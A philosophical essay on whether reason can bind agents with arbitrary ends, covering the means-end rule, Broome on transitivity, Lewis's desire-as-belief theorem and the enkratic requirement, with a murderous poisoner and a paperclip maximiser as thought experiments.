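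This weakens one argument for the Humean view. We cannot say that moral norms fail to bind the poisoner simply because she doesn't value following them, since the means-end rule would fail the same test. But her critics can't show that moral norms do bind her just by telling her that it is wrong to ignore the wrongness of murder, because she could know and ignore that moral fact too. If morality binds her, it must do so in some way other than by giving her more moral facts.

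Caj Strandberg argues that even a Humean theory of rationality can allow for moral reasons that do not depend on anyone's actual desires. He bases this on a distinction between the desires from which an agent starts to deliberate and the rational principle she uses in deliberating, which need not be another desire. But anyone who proposes a moral principle for this role still has to show that a rational agent would use it.

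### Whether the means-end rule is special

James Dreier accepts the regress but thinks it favours Hume. His *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997) gives the means-end rule a status that moral rules lack. An agent who was never moved to take the means to her ends could not act on any reason we offered her, because even a reason that appealed to her desires would leave her as unmoved as Nora. She would already have to follow the rule to use a reason for following it. The poisoner rejects morality but can still act on many other reasons, so she can ask why she should care that murder is wrong, and she could use an answer if we had one.

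Dreier's argument explains why we can demand a justification for moral rules but cannot sensibly demand one for the means-end rule. But concluding that no other rule is indispensable requires assuming that all of an agent's reasons come from her desires. A realist who thinks that a child's being in danger is itself a reason to help will say that Nora could respond to that reason without first finding a desire that helping would serve. The argument is therefore strongest against people who already agree with Hume that reasons come from desires.

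In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Christine Korsgaard argues that reason can require us to take the means to our ends only if it also requires us to have certain ends. Her example is Howard, who needs a course of injections to live past fifty but refuses them because he has a horror of needles. If his end is whatever he wants most at the moment, then his end is to avoid needles, and he is taking effective means to it. On this view, no one can ever violate the means-end rule, because whatever a person does reveals what she most wanted. We can say that Howard is failing to pursue his end only if what he wants most can differ from what he has made his end. Korsgaard thinks that making something an end is committing oneself to it as a kind of law, and she argues from there toward the moral law.

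A Humean can accept the difference without accepting that reason requires anyone to have particular ends. Nora intends to catch the ferry and does nothing about it, and we can see that something has gone wrong without deciding whether catching ferries is worthwhile. The rule could simply forbid the combination of intending an end, believing that a certain means is necessary, and not intending that means. A person could satisfy it equally well by dropping the end or by taking the means. Howard may have strong reasons to overcome his fear, based on everything else he wants from a longer life, even if no law of reason requires him to value his fifties.

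Korsgaard can reply that this rule is too weak. If Howard may give up the end of living past fifty whenever he sees a needle, and readopt it on the way home, he will never break the rule and never get the injections. He also needs a standard for when to keep an end. I think this is her best point, but it requires only some limit on how freely people abandon their ends, and a murderer who sticks to his plans can meet that requirement.

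Another response is to doubt that there is a means-end norm at all. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay argues that it must be reasonable to expect agents to comply with such a norm and possible for them to violate it. He finds interpretations that meet each condition, but none that meets both. In Nora's case, if intending to catch the ferry includes being disposed to leave for it, we can expect her to leave, but when she stays we may doubt that she really intended to catch it. If the intention includes no such disposition, she can have it and stay, but it is less clear why we should have expected her to leave. Finlay's argument threatens Korsgaard's position because she needs the means-end norm as a first example of a rule that binds us whatever we desire.

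But Finlay's dilemma may be too strict. A disposition can fail on a particular occasion, as when a careful typist makes a slip. Nora may be generally disposed to do what her ends require, which is why we credit her with having ends, and still fail to do it this evening.

In *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995), Simon Blackburn brings back the Tortoise to ask whether facts and reason together can control the will. The Tortoise can accept any number of facts and judgments about what is reasonable and still ask why it should act. Blackburn concludes that deliberation can end in a choice only if something else is present that fact and reason cannot control, a role Hume gives to the passions. This conclusion applies to means-end and moral rules alike.

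If Blackburn is right, no moral fact can compel the poisoner to stop, just as no fact about ferries can compel Nora to stand up. This does not show that either of them is free of rational requirements. We still think Carroll's Tortoise ought to accept Z when it refuses to, and we could not criticise anyone for breaking a rule that compelled everyone to follow it.

### How a fact comes to control what a mind does

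Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a mechanical version of the puzzle in *Created Already In Motion* (2008). He pictures a mind as having a pool of beliefs. To reason, the mind needs what he calls a dynamic, a process that adds Y to the pool whenever the pool contains X and "if X, then Y". A rock has no such process, so nobody can argue it into believing Y.

Acting requires a dynamic as well. Yudkowsky invents the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes two things:

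- If a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling them off is fuzzle.
- There is a toddler on the train tracks.

The mind can infer that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it will do nothing unless it also has a process that sends fuzzle actions to whatever controls its limbs. If it also believed that sending fuzzle actions to its limbs is fuzzle, it would still do nothing. We could prove to it that minds with this process are more fuzzle, but the proof would make a difference only if it already had a process for rewriting itself to become more fuzzle.

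One reader objected that the regress starts again, because the mind would need a second dynamic telling it to run the first, then a third, and so on. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things". That seems right, since a stone needs no instruction to fall, and a mind needs no instruction to run the process by which it infers Y. The process may still be unreliable. As another reader observed, people can see the word "aqueduct", know that *aqua* is Latin for water, and never connect the two.

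A fact can affect what a mind does only if the mind is built to act on it. A paperclip maximiser is built to act on facts about the number of paperclips. It may also believe that killing is wrong, but none of its processes makes that belief affect its actions. This is a good objection to the view that a sufficiently compelling argument would move every possible mind.

But it explains what causes a mind to make an inference, not whether the inference is good. Consider two minds that both believe that if it has rained, the street is wet. The first learns that it has rained and infers that the street is wet. The second learns that the street is wet and infers that it has rained, although a street-cleaning lorry has just gone by. Each has a dynamic that makes it infer as it does. Only the first reasons well, but we cannot tell this from how the two minds work unless we already have a standard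 for good reasoning. As one of Yudkowsky's readers complained, the fact that a mind has to start somewhere does not show that it starts in the right place.

A Humean could decide that there is nothing more to ask once we have described how a mind works. But then she could not say that the Tortoise reasons badly, or that Nora or the poisoner is irrational. Most Humeans want to keep the criticisms of the Tortoise and Nora. Fehige, in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational, but our ends cannot. So these Humeans need a standard that doesn't merely describe what each mind does, and they usually choose coherence among the agent's own attitudes.

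### Maurice's holiday

John Broome argues that coherence alone cannot do this. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference is irrational, not even Hume's example of preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational but thinks that some patterns of preference are. The standard example is circular preferences, which violate transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefer *a* to *c*.

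Broome's character Maurice has circular preferences among three ways to spend a holiday, though each preference makes sense. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in, whereas choosing Rome over the mountains strikes him as cultured.

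We can remove the circle by describing his options more finely. Staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the mountains is another, worse one. We can then give the four outcomes utilities that fit all his choices:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 4 |
| Rome | 3 |
| Mountaineering | 2 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 1 |

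When Maurice chooses between home and Rome, he compares utilities of 4 and 3 and stays at home. When he chooses between Rome and the mountains, he compares 3 and 2 and goes to Rome. When he chooses between the mountains and home, he compares 2 and 1 and goes climbing. He maximises utility every time.

But we can remove any circle of preferences by splitting outcomes this way, so transitivity seems to rule out nothing. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) gives the example of Herb, an investor whose only objective is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen but likes buying it when the alternative is Renault. If we split "Fiat" into two outcomes, as we split "home", the circle disappears.

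Strictly speaking, transitivity still rules out some preferences. If Maurice prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to visiting Rome, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer the first option to mountaineering. But he can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available and he stays at home, he has turned down mountaineering. Broome calls the preferences that someone could act on in a choice practical preferences, and he concludes that for a Humean, rationality "does not constrain practical preferences" at all.

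To give transitivity some force, we have to say which differences between outcomes count. Broome suggests either requiring people to be indifferent to some distinctions or treating outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Both approaches require us to judge what it is rational to care about. If turning down the mountains would be cowardly, Maurice may care about that difference, and his preferences do not violate transitivity. Herb has no such justification. But a Humean cannot make this judgment, because she thinks people may prefer anything to anything else, provided they are consistent. Broome writes that she must "either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

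His point also applies to experimental evidence of incoherence. In a study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), people had to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everybody. But when the researchers described the certain outcome as 400 deaths, most preferred the gamble. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, points out that these preferences are inconsistent only if the two descriptions present the same decision. We assume they do because we think only the numbers of people who live and die matter here.

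If Broome is right, some preferences are irrational in themselves, and a Humean can't dismiss the idea that the paperclip maximiser's preference for killing is one of them. But this would still have to be shown, and even Maurice's case is hard to settle. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend a holiday at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit any. To decide whether feeling silly justifies his preference, as cowardice did, we need to know whether it makes staying at home worse in the relevant way. We can hardly decide that without first deciding whether it is rational for him to care about feeling silly.

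A Humean can reply that we should ask Maurice what *he* cares about. Dreier proposed such a test in *Rational preference* (1996). Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he had not noticed the circle in them, or if he had noticed it but did not care how the options related to one another. If he does care about turning down the mountains, we can ask him to imagine a comparison he will never face in practice, between mountaineering and staying at home having turned down only Rome. If he prefers to stay at home, his preferences are coherent.

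Mamou objects that the test doesn't suit everyone. He describes Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed at home, so she chooses home over Rome. To make sense of her choices, we must split "Rome", not "home", into two options, and she may well prefer the mountains to staying at home whatever else she has turned down. She would fail a test designed for Maurice. Dreier could extend the test to all such comparisons, but Mamou thinks it implausible that people must settle so many imaginary choices before we count them as rational. This burden seems tolerable to me, since we need to ask about these choices only when someone's actual choices appear circular.

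Mamou's own defence is that decision theory always starts from a description of the options that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. Maurice cannot claim that both the list of three options and the list of four are complete. He is incoherent if the list of three is complete, but not if the list of four is. Decision theory does not determine which list is right, and Mamou thinks it unfair to blame the theory, or the moderate Humean, for that. This defence protects the theory, but Broome's question now arises earlier, when the options are described, and Mamou admits that an argument against Humeans might still succeed there.

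The Humean has a better answer in the case of Herb, whose choices can work against his own objective. Suppose he owns Fiat shares and pays €1 to exchange them for Volkswagen shares, €1 to exchange those for Renault shares, and €1 to get the Fiat shares back. He has the shares he started with and €3 less. Since he wants only a high return, he has done badly by his own standard, and we can see this without judging what is worth caring about. If he cared about the comparisons for their own sake and thought them worth the fees, the Humean would have no grounds to criticize him. Transitivity would then give us no reason to criticize his choices alone, as Broome said, though it could still give us reason to criticize his choices together with what he cares about. A Humean who thinks of rationality as coherence among all of a person's attitudes may be content with that.

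## Whether desire can be tied to belief about what is good

Herb's circular trading was irrational because his choices did not fit his objective. If rationality is coherence among all of a person's attitudes, it might also require her desires to fit her beliefs about what is good. Suppose the paperclip agent believes that it would be good for people to survive but has no desire that they survive. Under that requirement, it would be incoherent even if it did not already value doing right, much as Nora is incoherent when she intends to catch the ferry but stays in the café.

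The simplest rule of this kind says that a rational agent desires each thing exactly as strongly as it believes the thing would be good. Philosophers call this the desire-as-belief thesis. David Lewis formulated it in 1988 to refute it.

Lewis's *Desire as belief* (reprinted 1999) opens with a hiring decision. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an old friend of yours who is sensible and fair-minded, and Meane, who is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Hume's opponent says that a belief has moved you to act against your desires. Lewis answers that desires can be warm or cold. You would enjoy having Neiss as a colleague, while your desire to hire the best candidate gives you no pleasure, but that cold desire can still move you.

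Both sides can describe the vote in their own terms, so the example does not settle much. But even if a cold desire moved you, Hume's opponent could still suggest that any rational person with your belief must have a desire of matching strength. Lewis thought that decision theory could test this claim.

### Lewis's theorem

Let P(A) be how strongly a person believes that A is true, and V(A) how desirable she finds it that A be true. Lewis used a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people assign desirability to any proposition, including ones they can do nothing about:

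V(A) = Σ P(S|A) × V(A∧S)

Here S stands for each of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, and A∧S means that A and S are both true. Let A be the proposition that the department hires Meane. You think that Meane, if hired, has a 60% chance of staying for years, with a desirability of 0.8, and a 40% chance of leaving at once, with a desirability of 0.3. So V(A) = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6.

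Now let Å, pronounced "A-halo", be the proposition that A would be good. Lewis first supposed that things are simply good or not good, without degrees, and he measured desirability from 0 to 1, like probability. The desire-as-belief thesis is then

V(A) = P(Å)

If you desire the hire to degree 0.6, you must be 60% confident that it would be good.

Lewis also assumed that learning that A is true does not change how desirable A is, an assumption philosophers now call Invariance. The example makes this plausible. You worked out the desirability of the hire by supposing that it happens. When you learn that it has happened, you still think Meane has a 60% chance of staying, so you still get 0.6.

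Finally, Lewis assumed that people learn by conditionalisation, so that learning A moves your confidence in Å to P(Å|A). The argument then runs as follows:

1. Before you learn A, the thesis requires that V(A) = P(Å).
2. After you learn A, the thesis requires your new desirability for A to equal P(Å|A).
3. By Invariance, A is as desirable after you learn it as before.
4. Therefore, P(Å) = P(Å|A).

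The conclusion means that you must treat the truth of A as no evidence about whether A is good. Even if you do so at first, one more piece of information can make this impossible. Suppose you think all four combinations of A and Å are equally likely. The dean, who never lies, then tells you that at least one of two things is true: the department has hired Meane, or hiring Meane would be good. You rule out the combination in which neither is true.

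| | Before the dean speaks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hired, and it is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Hired, and it is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, but it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not hired, and it would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| P(Å) | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| P(Å given A) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

According to the thesis, you should now desire the hire to degree 2/3. But if you then learn that the department did hire Meane, the thesis requires you to lower your desire to 1/2, which violates Invariance. You cannot keep the thesis, Invariance and conditionalisation together, and Lewis gave up the thesis.

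Requiring only that desire be close to belief, or proportional to it, does not help. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, note that the gap can be large and in either direction. If the dean had told you that either the hire won't happen or it isn't good, P(Å) would have fallen to 1/3 and P(Å|A) to 0. The thesis is safe only in trivial cases, such as when you are already certain whether A is true.

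The theorem also matters to people who don't think that moral beliefs motivate by themselves. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, describes an ideal suggested by Graham Oddie, in which a person has true beliefs about what is good and desires each thing just as much as she believes it good. Under Lewis's argument, her desires can match her beliefs in this way for a moment, but they might stop matching as soon as somebody like the dean tells her something, even if she reasons perfectly.

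### Learning facts and learning values

The dean's message is odd because it combines a fact about the department with a claim about what would be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, consider a model that separates the two. Each possible world has a factual state, which covers who gets hired, and an evaluative state, which covers what is good. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of these two states. If you are 50% confident that the department will hire Meane and 50% confident that this would be good, your confidence in both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. When you learn who got the job, your confidence that hiring Meane would be good stays at 50%. The thesis and Invariance are therefore compatible as long as you learn only plain facts.

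Williams also thinks Lewis's argument is weakest here. We can accept that people should learn by conditionalisation without accepting that every proposition is something a person could coherently learn.

But people often learn facts that bear on what is good. If a careful committee hires Meane, its decision is some evidence that the hire was good. Bradley and List accept such cases and say that Invariance is implausible in them, because learning that careful people made a decision unsurprisingly makes you think better of it. This reply is less convincing than it sounds, because Jeffrey's formula measures the desirability of the hire supposing that the committee has made it. V(A) therefore already takes this evidence into account, while P(Å) does not, which suggests that the thesis compares desire with the wrong probability.

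### From probability to expected goodness

In the table, P(Å|A) was 1/2 both before and after the dean spoke. In 1989, the philosopher Huw Price proposed that desire should match this conditional probability, so that V(A) = P(Å|A). On Price's proposal, the dean's message causes no trouble. As Campbell (2017) explains in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis replied that Price's formula amounts to a different view, on which a rational agent desires A exactly as strongly as she expects something objectively good to happen if A is true. Lewis called this "desire by necessity" and did not try to refute it. He thought it was the wrong form of anti-Humeanism because it gives every rational agent the same ultimate desire.

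Campbell defends the original thesis in a similar way. He argues that if the thesis is true, P(Å) must be a conditional probability, the probability that something good happens given A. He thinks Lewis's argument begs the question because it treats Å as logically independent of A. But Lewis had argued in 1976 that no proposition can have a probability that always equals a given conditional probability. Campbell admits that Lewis could use this result against him, though he notes that it is controversial.

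The original thesis also has a fault that does not depend on learning. In *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015), Richard Bradley and H. Orri Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, when both fall overboard. You are 95% certain that it would be good to save Ann, and you find saving both friends about twice as desirable as saving only her. The thesis then implies that you should be about 190% certain that it would be good to save both, which is impossible. To avoid this result, you could be at most 50% certain that it would be good to save Ann. By the same reasoning, if six friends fell overboard, your confidence about each could be at most one in six.

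A defender of the thesis might deny that saving both is so much more desirable. In reply, Bradley and Stefánsson suppose that you see a 90% chance that saving Ann would be good and a 95% chance that saving both would be. The thesis then implies that saving both is only about 6% more desirable than saving Ann alone. But most people who had pulled Ann out of the water would go to great lengths to save Bob too, and this does not seem irrational.

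The trouble is that how sure we are that something is good differs from how good it is. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, therefore proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness:

V(A) = Σ g × P(G|A)

Here G is the proposition that the world is good to degree g, and we add up the products for every degree. Suppose only the number of survivors matters, so that a world is good to degree 2 if both friends live, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each friend has a 10% chance of surviving, whatever happens to the other. If Ann survives, the expected goodness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and if both survive it is 2. You can therefore want both to survive almost twice as much as you want Ann to survive, while being certain that each rescue would be good.

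Broome holds that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this formula. They disagree only about what makes a world good. A Humean thinks a world's goodness ultimately depends on what people desire, and an anti-Humean denies this. Bradley and Stefánsson show that once we sort worlds by how good they are, Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's.

But if both sides can accept the formula, it can't by itself show that the paperclip agent is irrational. If we measure the goodness of a world by the number of clips in it, the agent desires the deadly act to degree 100 and the harmless one to degree 60, as the formula requires. To criticise the agent, we would have to measure goodness morally and insist that reason requires everyone to desire what is good in that sense. That requirement is Lewis's desire by necessity with degrees added, and it is close to what pragmatist needed in 2013. Jeffrey's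 theory doesn't include it, since the theory allows for agents who desire only clips as well as agents who desire moral goodness.

Even this view may be limited by a theorem. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

### Why a Humean might accept the thesis

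Lewis presented desire-as-belief as a view for Hume's opponents, but Bradley and Stefánsson think that Humeans could accept it too. The thesis concerns what rational people desire. It does not say that desires are a kind of belief, or that beliefs can move people without desires. Bradley and Stefánsson credit Ruth Weintraub with the point that the thesis would be uninteresting as a claim about everyone's psychology, since anyone who wants a cigarette but believes it would be bad to have one is a counterexample. In defending the Humean theory of motivation, Michael Smith explicitly allowed that rationality may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires.

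The thesis also leaves open what "good" means. A Humean can take it to mean "what would satisfy my considered desires". On that reading, the thesis is that you should desire each thing to the degree that you believe it would satisfy your considered desires. People often fail to do this, for example when they long for a promotion they know they will hate, but many Humeans would call that a failure of rationality.

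Lewis's argument does not depend on what "good" means, so if it works, it refutes the Humean reading too. We therefore cannot use it to decide whether Hume was right about morality.

### Does good news stay good?

Bradley and Stefánsson think Lewis's argument fails because Invariance contradicts Jeffrey's theory. In that theory, the desirability of a proposition measures how much you would welcome the news that it is true. A tautology such as "it will rain or it won't" is never news, so its desirability never changes and is set by convention at zero. Jeffrey's formula then implies that the desirability of any proposition approaches zero as you become certain of it.

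Suppose you are waiting for a test result. Being healthy is worth 100 to you and being ill 0, and you think each is equally likely. Your prospects are worth 50, so learning that you are healthy would improve them by 50. If you become 90% confident that you are healthy, your prospects are worth 90, so good news would add only 10 and bad news would take away 90. Once you are certain that you are healthy, hearing it adds nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they do not already have.

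Lewis argued for Invariance by dividing each proposition into cases so specific that each includes a complete hypothesis about what is good. He said that we value each case according to the hypothesis in it, whatever we believe ourselves. If pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer forever, that would be good, although Lewis thought there was almost no chance of this being so. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a case would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good for rain to be good.

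However, Invariance is false only of the value of *news*. In the example, being healthy was worth 100 to you whether or not you knew you were. If the thesis concerns this quantity, Invariance holds and Lewis's argument works. A moral realist may well prefer this reading, because it would be strange to become less confident that Ann's rescue was good just because we had learned that she was safe. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the realist's ranking of worlds never changes, only the numbers that represent it. They are right about the ranking, but the thesis equates desire with a degree of belief, and a realist will not want her beliefs about what is good to depend on where a scale's zero is set. On either reading, the example of Ann and Bob refutes the simple thesis.

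Causal decision theory offers another way to reject Invariance. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek examine Lewis's argument under rival versions of decision theory, including this one. Imagine a player in Newcomb's problem who has not yet decided how many boxes to take and thinks there is a 50% chance that the opaque box contains the million. By causal reasoning, taking both boxes is worth 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 to her. But if she learns that she will take both, she lowers her estimate of that chance to 10%, and the value of taking both falls to $101,000, so learning what she will do has changed how desirable it is.

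Williams argues that causal decision theory does little to help the thesis. He shows that under two standard formulations of the theory, Lewis's argument still applies to agents who already know the relevant chances or causal facts. A third formulation, which relies on what *would* happen if the agent acted, avoids the argument. But Williams argues that on some leading accounts of such conditionals, this formulation implies that you should accept two sweets in exchange for a tiny risk of hell, because it gives that risk no weight.

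### When "good" shifts with the agent's mind

Bradley and Stefánsson think a version of the thesis with many degrees of goodness can survive if "good to degree 50" can pick out different worlds at different times. Before the test result, it picked out the worlds in which you are healthy. Once you know you are healthy, those worlds are good only to degree 0, because the news that you are healthy would add nothing. Your desire to be healthy and your belief about how good that is both fall from 50 to 0, so they still match.

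Hájek and Pettit had already suggested that Lewis's argument fails if "good" is indexical, like "here", which refers to different places depending on who says it. Lewis assumed that for each A there is a single proposition Å, the same for every agent at every time. If "A is good" can instead express different propositions as an agent's state of mind changes, the dean's message need not separate desire from belief. After he speaks, Å has a probability of 2/3, but "hiring Meane is good" may now express a narrower proposition. Suppose this proposition is true in all the cases where Å was true and the department hired Meane, but in only half the cases where Å was true and the department did not hire him. Its probability is then 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2, and its probability given that the department hired Meane is also 1/2.

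Lewis anticipated this reply and thought it was "too easy". For almost any degree of desire, we can find some proposition that the agent believes to the same degree, but that is no reason to think the proposition is about what is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit answer that "an easy victory is still a victory", and that some established moral theories do make evaluative words indexical. One holds that when I call something good, I am saying that I approve of it. On this view, two people who seem to disagree about what is good may both be right. Hájek and Pettit suggest that the two people could still have something to discuss if they assume that their minds are alike, since a difference in approval would then be a sign that at least one of them had made a mistake.

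This theory does not suit our puzzle, which assumes that moral facts do not depend on what anyone approves of. On such a theory, the paperclip agent could truthfully call its killings good. But "right" may be indexical in a way that a realist can accept. Some philosophers hold that the right act is the one with the most expected goodness given what the agent believes. A doctor who prescribes the drug that her evidence supports then does the right thing even if the patient turns out to have a rare allergy. What is right for her to do changes as she learns more, even though what counts as good is the same for everyone.

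If so, a realist can consistently say that the doctor should desire each option as strongly as she believes it is right. But Hájek and Pettit claim only that such views are consistent. They suspect that Hume could have tolerated them, because he wanted to separate desires from beliefs about a world that does not depend on desire.

### Desires that fit the facts

We can also ask whether a desire fits the world, as a belief does when it is true. Williams (2023), in *Aptness and means-end coherence*, calls a person's desire for an option apt to the extent that it matches how good the result would actually be, judged by what she ultimately cares about. Suppose she cares only about money and exactly one of two raffle tickets will win $10. One ticket is in fact worth 10 to her and the other 0, but she doesn't know which. If she desires each ticket to degree 4, we can measure her error by squaring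 the differences, as statisticians do:

(10 − 4)² + (0 − 4)² = 36 + 16 = 52

If she desired each ticket to degree 5, her error would be 25 + 25 = 50 whichever ticket won, so her actual desires are worse than these however the raffle turns out. Williams proves that any set of desires that violates causal decision theory has this defect. This gives people a reason to be coherent even if they do not care about coherence. But the paperclip agent's desires are perfectly apt, because it ultimately cares only about clips and knows how many each act would yield.

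The same mathematics works if we replace what a person cares about with an objective standard. A hedonist, for example, could measure how good a result is by the pleasure and pain in it. An agent that cared only about clips would then have desires further from the right values than they needed to be, whatever the world was like. However, Williams points out that this would be an argument for coherently pursuing what we have presupposed to be valuable, not for coherence itself. It fails the triviality test because it gives an agent no reason why its desires should match the amount of pleasure in the world.

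### Looser links between belief and desire

Lewis's theorem concerns views on which the strength of a desire matches a degree of belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains, Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie instead hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good. An appearance can differ from a belief, as when two lines look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are the same length. Lewis's argument therefore does not apply. But this view also places a weaker requirement on the paperclip agent. Oddie thinks that believing an act is best without desiring to do it involves some tension but is not incoherent.

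A requirement about intentions would also avoid the theorem. Such a requirement could forbid you to conclude that you ought to do something without intending to do it. It would not require your desires to have any particular strength. You could meet it by concluding that you ought to vote for Meane and intending to do so, even if you want Neiss as a colleague much more than you want to hire the better philosopher. If the dean's message changes your mind about how you ought to vote, you can meet the requirement by changing your intention. The poisoner who concludes that she ought not to kill her partner, and pours the poison anyway, violates it however much she wants the firm.

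## The requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do

The weak-willed poisoner breaks a requirement of rationality that Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, calls enkrasia. In its simple form, enkrasia is the requirement to intend to do whatever you believe you ought to do. Someone who breaks it is akratic, from the Greek for lacking self-command.

The requirement concerns intentions because people can fail to act as they think they should without any fault in their reasoning. Reisner (2013), in *Is the Enkratic Principle a Requirement of Rationality?*, imagines a man who believes he ought to ride a unicorn and rides a horse with a narwhal horn glued to its forehead. He fails to do what he thinks he ought to do only because he is wrong about the horse. People can also be akratic while doing what they believe they should. Coates, in *The Enkratic Requirement*, describes Sara, who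 is tipsy and believes she should drink no more alcohol. She decides to have another beer but picks up a non-alcoholic one by mistake. She is still akratic, because she intended to drink alcohol.

### Broome's full version

The simple form needs some exceptions. Broome's full version has four clauses. Applied to the poisoner, it requires that if, at some moment,

1. she believes that she herself ought to spare her partner,
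2. she believes that if she intended to spare her partner, she would do so because of that intention, and
3. she believes that if she did not intend to, then for that reason she would not spare her partner,

then, at that same moment,

4. she intends to spare her partner.

The requirement includes the word "herself" because people can have duties without knowing it. Frápolli and Villanueva (2015), in *Enkrasia and de se Ascriptions*, discuss Broome's example of a sailor who believes that the ship's mate ought to learn astral navigation. The previous mate has just fallen overboard and the sailor has taken his place, but nobody has told the sailor yet. He is not irrational if he does not intend to learn navigation.

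The second clause makes an exception for things beyond a person's power. A man stuck at a snowbound airport may believe he ought to be at his sister's wedding, but he need not intend to be there if he thinks that intending it would make no difference. The third clause makes an exception for things that will happen anyway. Someone who thinks she ought to be sober by morning, and knows she will be, does not have to intend it. Broome also has a shorter version that replaces both clauses with the person's belief that the matter is up to her. Neither exception applies to the poisoner, who knows she is holding the vial.

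Heinzelmann explains in *Rationality is not coherence* that "ought" has a restricted meaning in this requirement. The requirement excludes the "ought" of prediction, as in "These raspberries ought to ripen in June". The "ought" must also concern what the person who has the belief ought to do, so Alex's belief that "Alex ought to get a severe punishment" does not count, because it does not give Alex anything to do. Finally, the "ought" must be all-things-considered. If a dieter thinks she ought to have dessert as far as pleasure goes, but concludes that on balance she ought to skip it, the requirement applies only to that conclusion.

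In his *Précis* (2015), Broome identifies the central "ought" as the one for which enkrasia holds, so the requirement can hardly turn out to be false of it. This leaves open whether believing that an act is morally wrong amounts to believing that one ought, in this sense, not to do it.

### Two ways to comply

The requirement has a narrow and a wide reading. If B stands for "she believes", O for "she ought to", I for "she intends to" and R for "rationality requires", we can write them as follows for an act *a*:

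- Narrow scope: B(O*a*) → R(I*a*)
- Wide scope: R(B(O*a*) → I*a*)

On the narrow reading, rationality requires a person to intend to do *a* as soon as she believes that she ought to do it. On the wide reading, rationality requires only that she not have the belief without the intention, so she can comply by forming the intention or by giving up the belief.

The difference matters most when the belief is bad. Suppose a man has convinced himself, against all the evidence, that he ought to burn down his neighbour's barn. On the narrow reading, rationality requires him to intend arson. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe the general worry, which philosophers call bootstrapping, that an immoral or unreasonable attitude could wrongly justify further attitudes of the same sort. The wide reading, which Broome adopts, avoids this result because the man can comply by giving up his belief about the barn.

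But the wide reading also seems to make it easy for the poisoner to comply. She can stop believing that she ought to spare her partner, perhaps by telling herself that her partner was planning to cheat her.

She cannot do this if she is also fully e-rational. If her evidence shows that she ought to spare her partner, epistemic rationality requires her to go on believing it. Nor can she pretend that the matter is out of her hands, because her evidence rules that out too. The only way left to comply is to form the intention:

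1. R(B(O*a*))
2. R(B(O*a*) → I*a*)
3. Therefore, R(I*a*)

Both premises are necessary. If only the first were true, she could keep her belief and pour the poison without breaking any requirement, and if only the second were true, she could drop the belief whenever it became inconvenient. The 2013 commenter did not consider a requirement that connects belief to intention.

R may stand for a different standard in each premise, epistemic rationality in the one about evidence and practical rationality in the one about intentions. Even so, nobody in the poisoner's position can meet both standards without intending to spare her partner. Suppose, similarly, that the law requires cyclists to wear a helmet, and a club requires any member who wears a helmet to wear gloves too. Neither rule requires everyone to wear gloves, but a cyclist in the club can't follow both without wearing them.

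This argument does not assume that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. In his *Précis*, Broome says that his account is consistent with treating a belief about what one ought to do as an ordinary belief. People can reason from the belief to the intention, and he regards such reasoning as something they actively do. This gives cautious internalists, who claim only that moral judgments move *rational* people, part of the explanation they needed for that claim. A person can judge that she ought to spare her partner and feel nothing, but she is irrational if she does not form the intention to do so.

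### Who escapes the requirement

The argument has a weak point in its first premise, which concerns what the poisoner believes she ought to do, all things considered. This belief is different from the belief that an act is morally wrong, and how much the difference matters depends on the person.

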